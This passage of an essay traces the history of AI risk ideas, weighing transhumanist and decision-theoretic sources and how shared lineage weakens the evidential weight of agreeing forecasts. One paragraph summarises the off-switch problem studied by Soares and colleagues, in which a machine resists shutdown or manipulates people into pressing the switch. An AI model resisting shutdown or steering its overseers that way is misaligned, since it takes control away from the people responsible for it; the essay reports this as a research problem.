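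Muehlhauser told readers that the history could show how often people reach conclusions about AI risk independently. He was not trying to prove that later writers got their ideas from earlier ones, and he said he had found no good idea in the old literature that he had not already met elsewhere. The later writers had evidently reinvented the old ideas or heard of them second-hand. For example, Good suggested in 1982 that people might build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the problems of ethics. Yudkowsky made the same proposal at 17, and there is no sign that he got it from Good.

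*History of AI Risk Thought*, the AI risk community's own short history by pedrochaves et al., blurs this difference. It presents Butler, Good and the Extropians as one story, and says that Minsky's ideas "resonate closely" with Yudkowsky's later work, which shows similarity but not influence. It also dates the first explicit statement of the risk to 1970, although Muehlhauser, its main source, quotes Good writing in 1959 about the extermination of the human race.

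Calling these roots "mainstream science" is also generous, because the people were eminent but were speculating outside their published research, and their colleagues mostly ignored them. Turing admitted in 1950 that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views on machine intelligence. Burden and colleagues recall that Martin Rees, the British astronomer, placed Vinge and Kurzweil at the edge of "the visionary fringe" or beyond it. Rees himself worried about human extinction and later founded a centre at Cambridge to study it. His co-founder was Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and one of Torres's TESCREALists, so by the 2010s the respectable and transhumanist lines had joined.

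### A fork with two sources

A third reading fits the record better than either of these. In this reading, the AI risk writers branch off from the transhumanists, keeping the forecast and the hope for a vast future but taking much of their worry about goals from elsewhere.

Minsky is the clearest documented link between the two camps. He welcomed machine successors, while Yudkowsky came to fear them. Yudkowsky credited him by name for the Riemann example, a warning that AI risk writers went on to use. The warning did not convert Yudkowsky immediately, since his alarm came two years later.

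Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing between uncertain outcomes, was another source. Burden and colleagues describe a shift in the 2000s, when researchers stopped merely speculating and began to treat an AI as an agent that maximises expected value. Nate Soares and others later used this method to study a machine with an off switch. They asked what value the designers should give to letting someone press it:

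- If the value is too low, the machine gains by resisting.
- If it is too high, the machine gains by making people press the switch.
- If the designers set it so that the machine is indifferent, it takes reckless risks and forces a shutdown unless things go extremely well.

Good had described the first problem in 1970, with his machine that hires its own operators. Soares and his colleagues show that the other two settings fail as well. Their analysis assumes nothing about posthumans or space colonisation, so someone who found transhumanism ridiculous could accept every step. It does assume that the machine acts as a consistent maximiser. Humans don't act this way, and nobody has shown that advanced AI must.

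The two camps are hard to trace to separate sources, which weakens the case for two lineages. Good contributed both the idea of an intelligence explosion and the worry about control. Vinge passed on both ideas, and Minsky held both. The worry also arose among the transhumanists. In 1997, two years after joining the Extropians, Bostrom asked in a paper on philosophical prediction whether people could program a superintelligence to be good, and whether it might outwit them.

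Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom inherited the verdict of catastrophe from Moravec, who had named the same dangers and decided to go ahead anyway. Yudkowsky inherited his early welcome of machine successors, at least in part, from Vinge and the Extropians, and he came to fear such machines after deciding that the welcome rested on a mistake. Bostrom inherited a forecast and added a warning to it.

### What the historians count as evidence

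Writers who trace the history of these ideas tend to choose a starting point that suits them. Muehlhauser began with Butler, and Torres looks to eugenics and Cosmism. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) begins with ceremonial burial and the claim that the desire to acquire new capacities is as old as our species, which makes transhumanism look like a normal part of human nature.

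In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the writings of Moravec, Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He also spent time among roboticists at Carnegie Mellon, Moravec's university. Both sets of writings describe a fallen world, a coming break in history, and a new realm where the faithful receive perfected bodies. The resemblance is real, and uploading does look like resurrection, but a pattern this general could come from shared hopes about death as easily as from scripture.

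Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, stresses a break with religion. In *X-Risk* (2020) he argued that an apocalypse gives history its meaning, whereas extinction would end all meaning, and that people could only grasp the second idea once they stopped assuming that the universe guarantees value. Yudkowsky's change of mind followed a similar pattern. Moynihan's evidence is earlier thinkers' books and letters, which show what they were able to conceive. On his account the fear belongs to a much longer intellectual history than the Extropians', but a history on that scale can't show who influenced whom in the 1990s.

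In *Human Extinction* (2023), Torres traces when people learned of ways that humanity could die, from the cooling of the Sun to nuclear war. The book also follows the ethical question of whether extinction would be bad only because of the deaths involved or also because of the lost future. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Sirius told Torres that the later chapters felt like a sudden move from geology into science fiction. That move marks the point at which transhumanists began to dominate the subject.

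In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned journalist, treats the Singularity, space colonies and longtermism as one promise of salvation through technology that also serves very rich men. He conducted interviews and checked the claims against science. This method is good at exposing physical impossibilities and financial interests. It is less suited to distinguishing Yudkowsky from the people Yudkowsky wants to stop, because Becker gives more weight to their shared patrons and hopes than to their opposite conclusions.

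### Ancestry and truth

A shared origin does not make an argument sound or unsound. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis would be no truer if his private views had been admirable, and Moravec's estimate of the brain would be no better if the Royal Society had published it. The same applies to the critics' arguments. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises another argument from Gebru and Torres's paper, that engineers cannot safely build a system whose uses nobody has defined. Whether that argument is sound does not depend on any link between transhumanists and eugenicists.

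Shared ancestry does matter when we count endorsements as evidence. Suppose a forecast is as likely to be true as false, and a competent forecaster is three times as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. One endorsement raises its probability to 75%. Three independent endorsements multiply the odds by 27 and raise it to about 96%. But if two of the forecasters copied the first, the probability is still 75%.

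Moravec, Vinge and Bostrom all predicted that computers would match the brain's power within a few decades, but Vinge and Bostrom used Moravec's figures, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than three separate studies would be. Hinton and Bengio revised their dates after seeing what neural networks could do, so their views on timing count as independent evidence. Their support adds less than their reputations suggest on the question of what goals the machines will have, because Hinton's argument echoes Bostrom's and Bengio has cited Bostrom.
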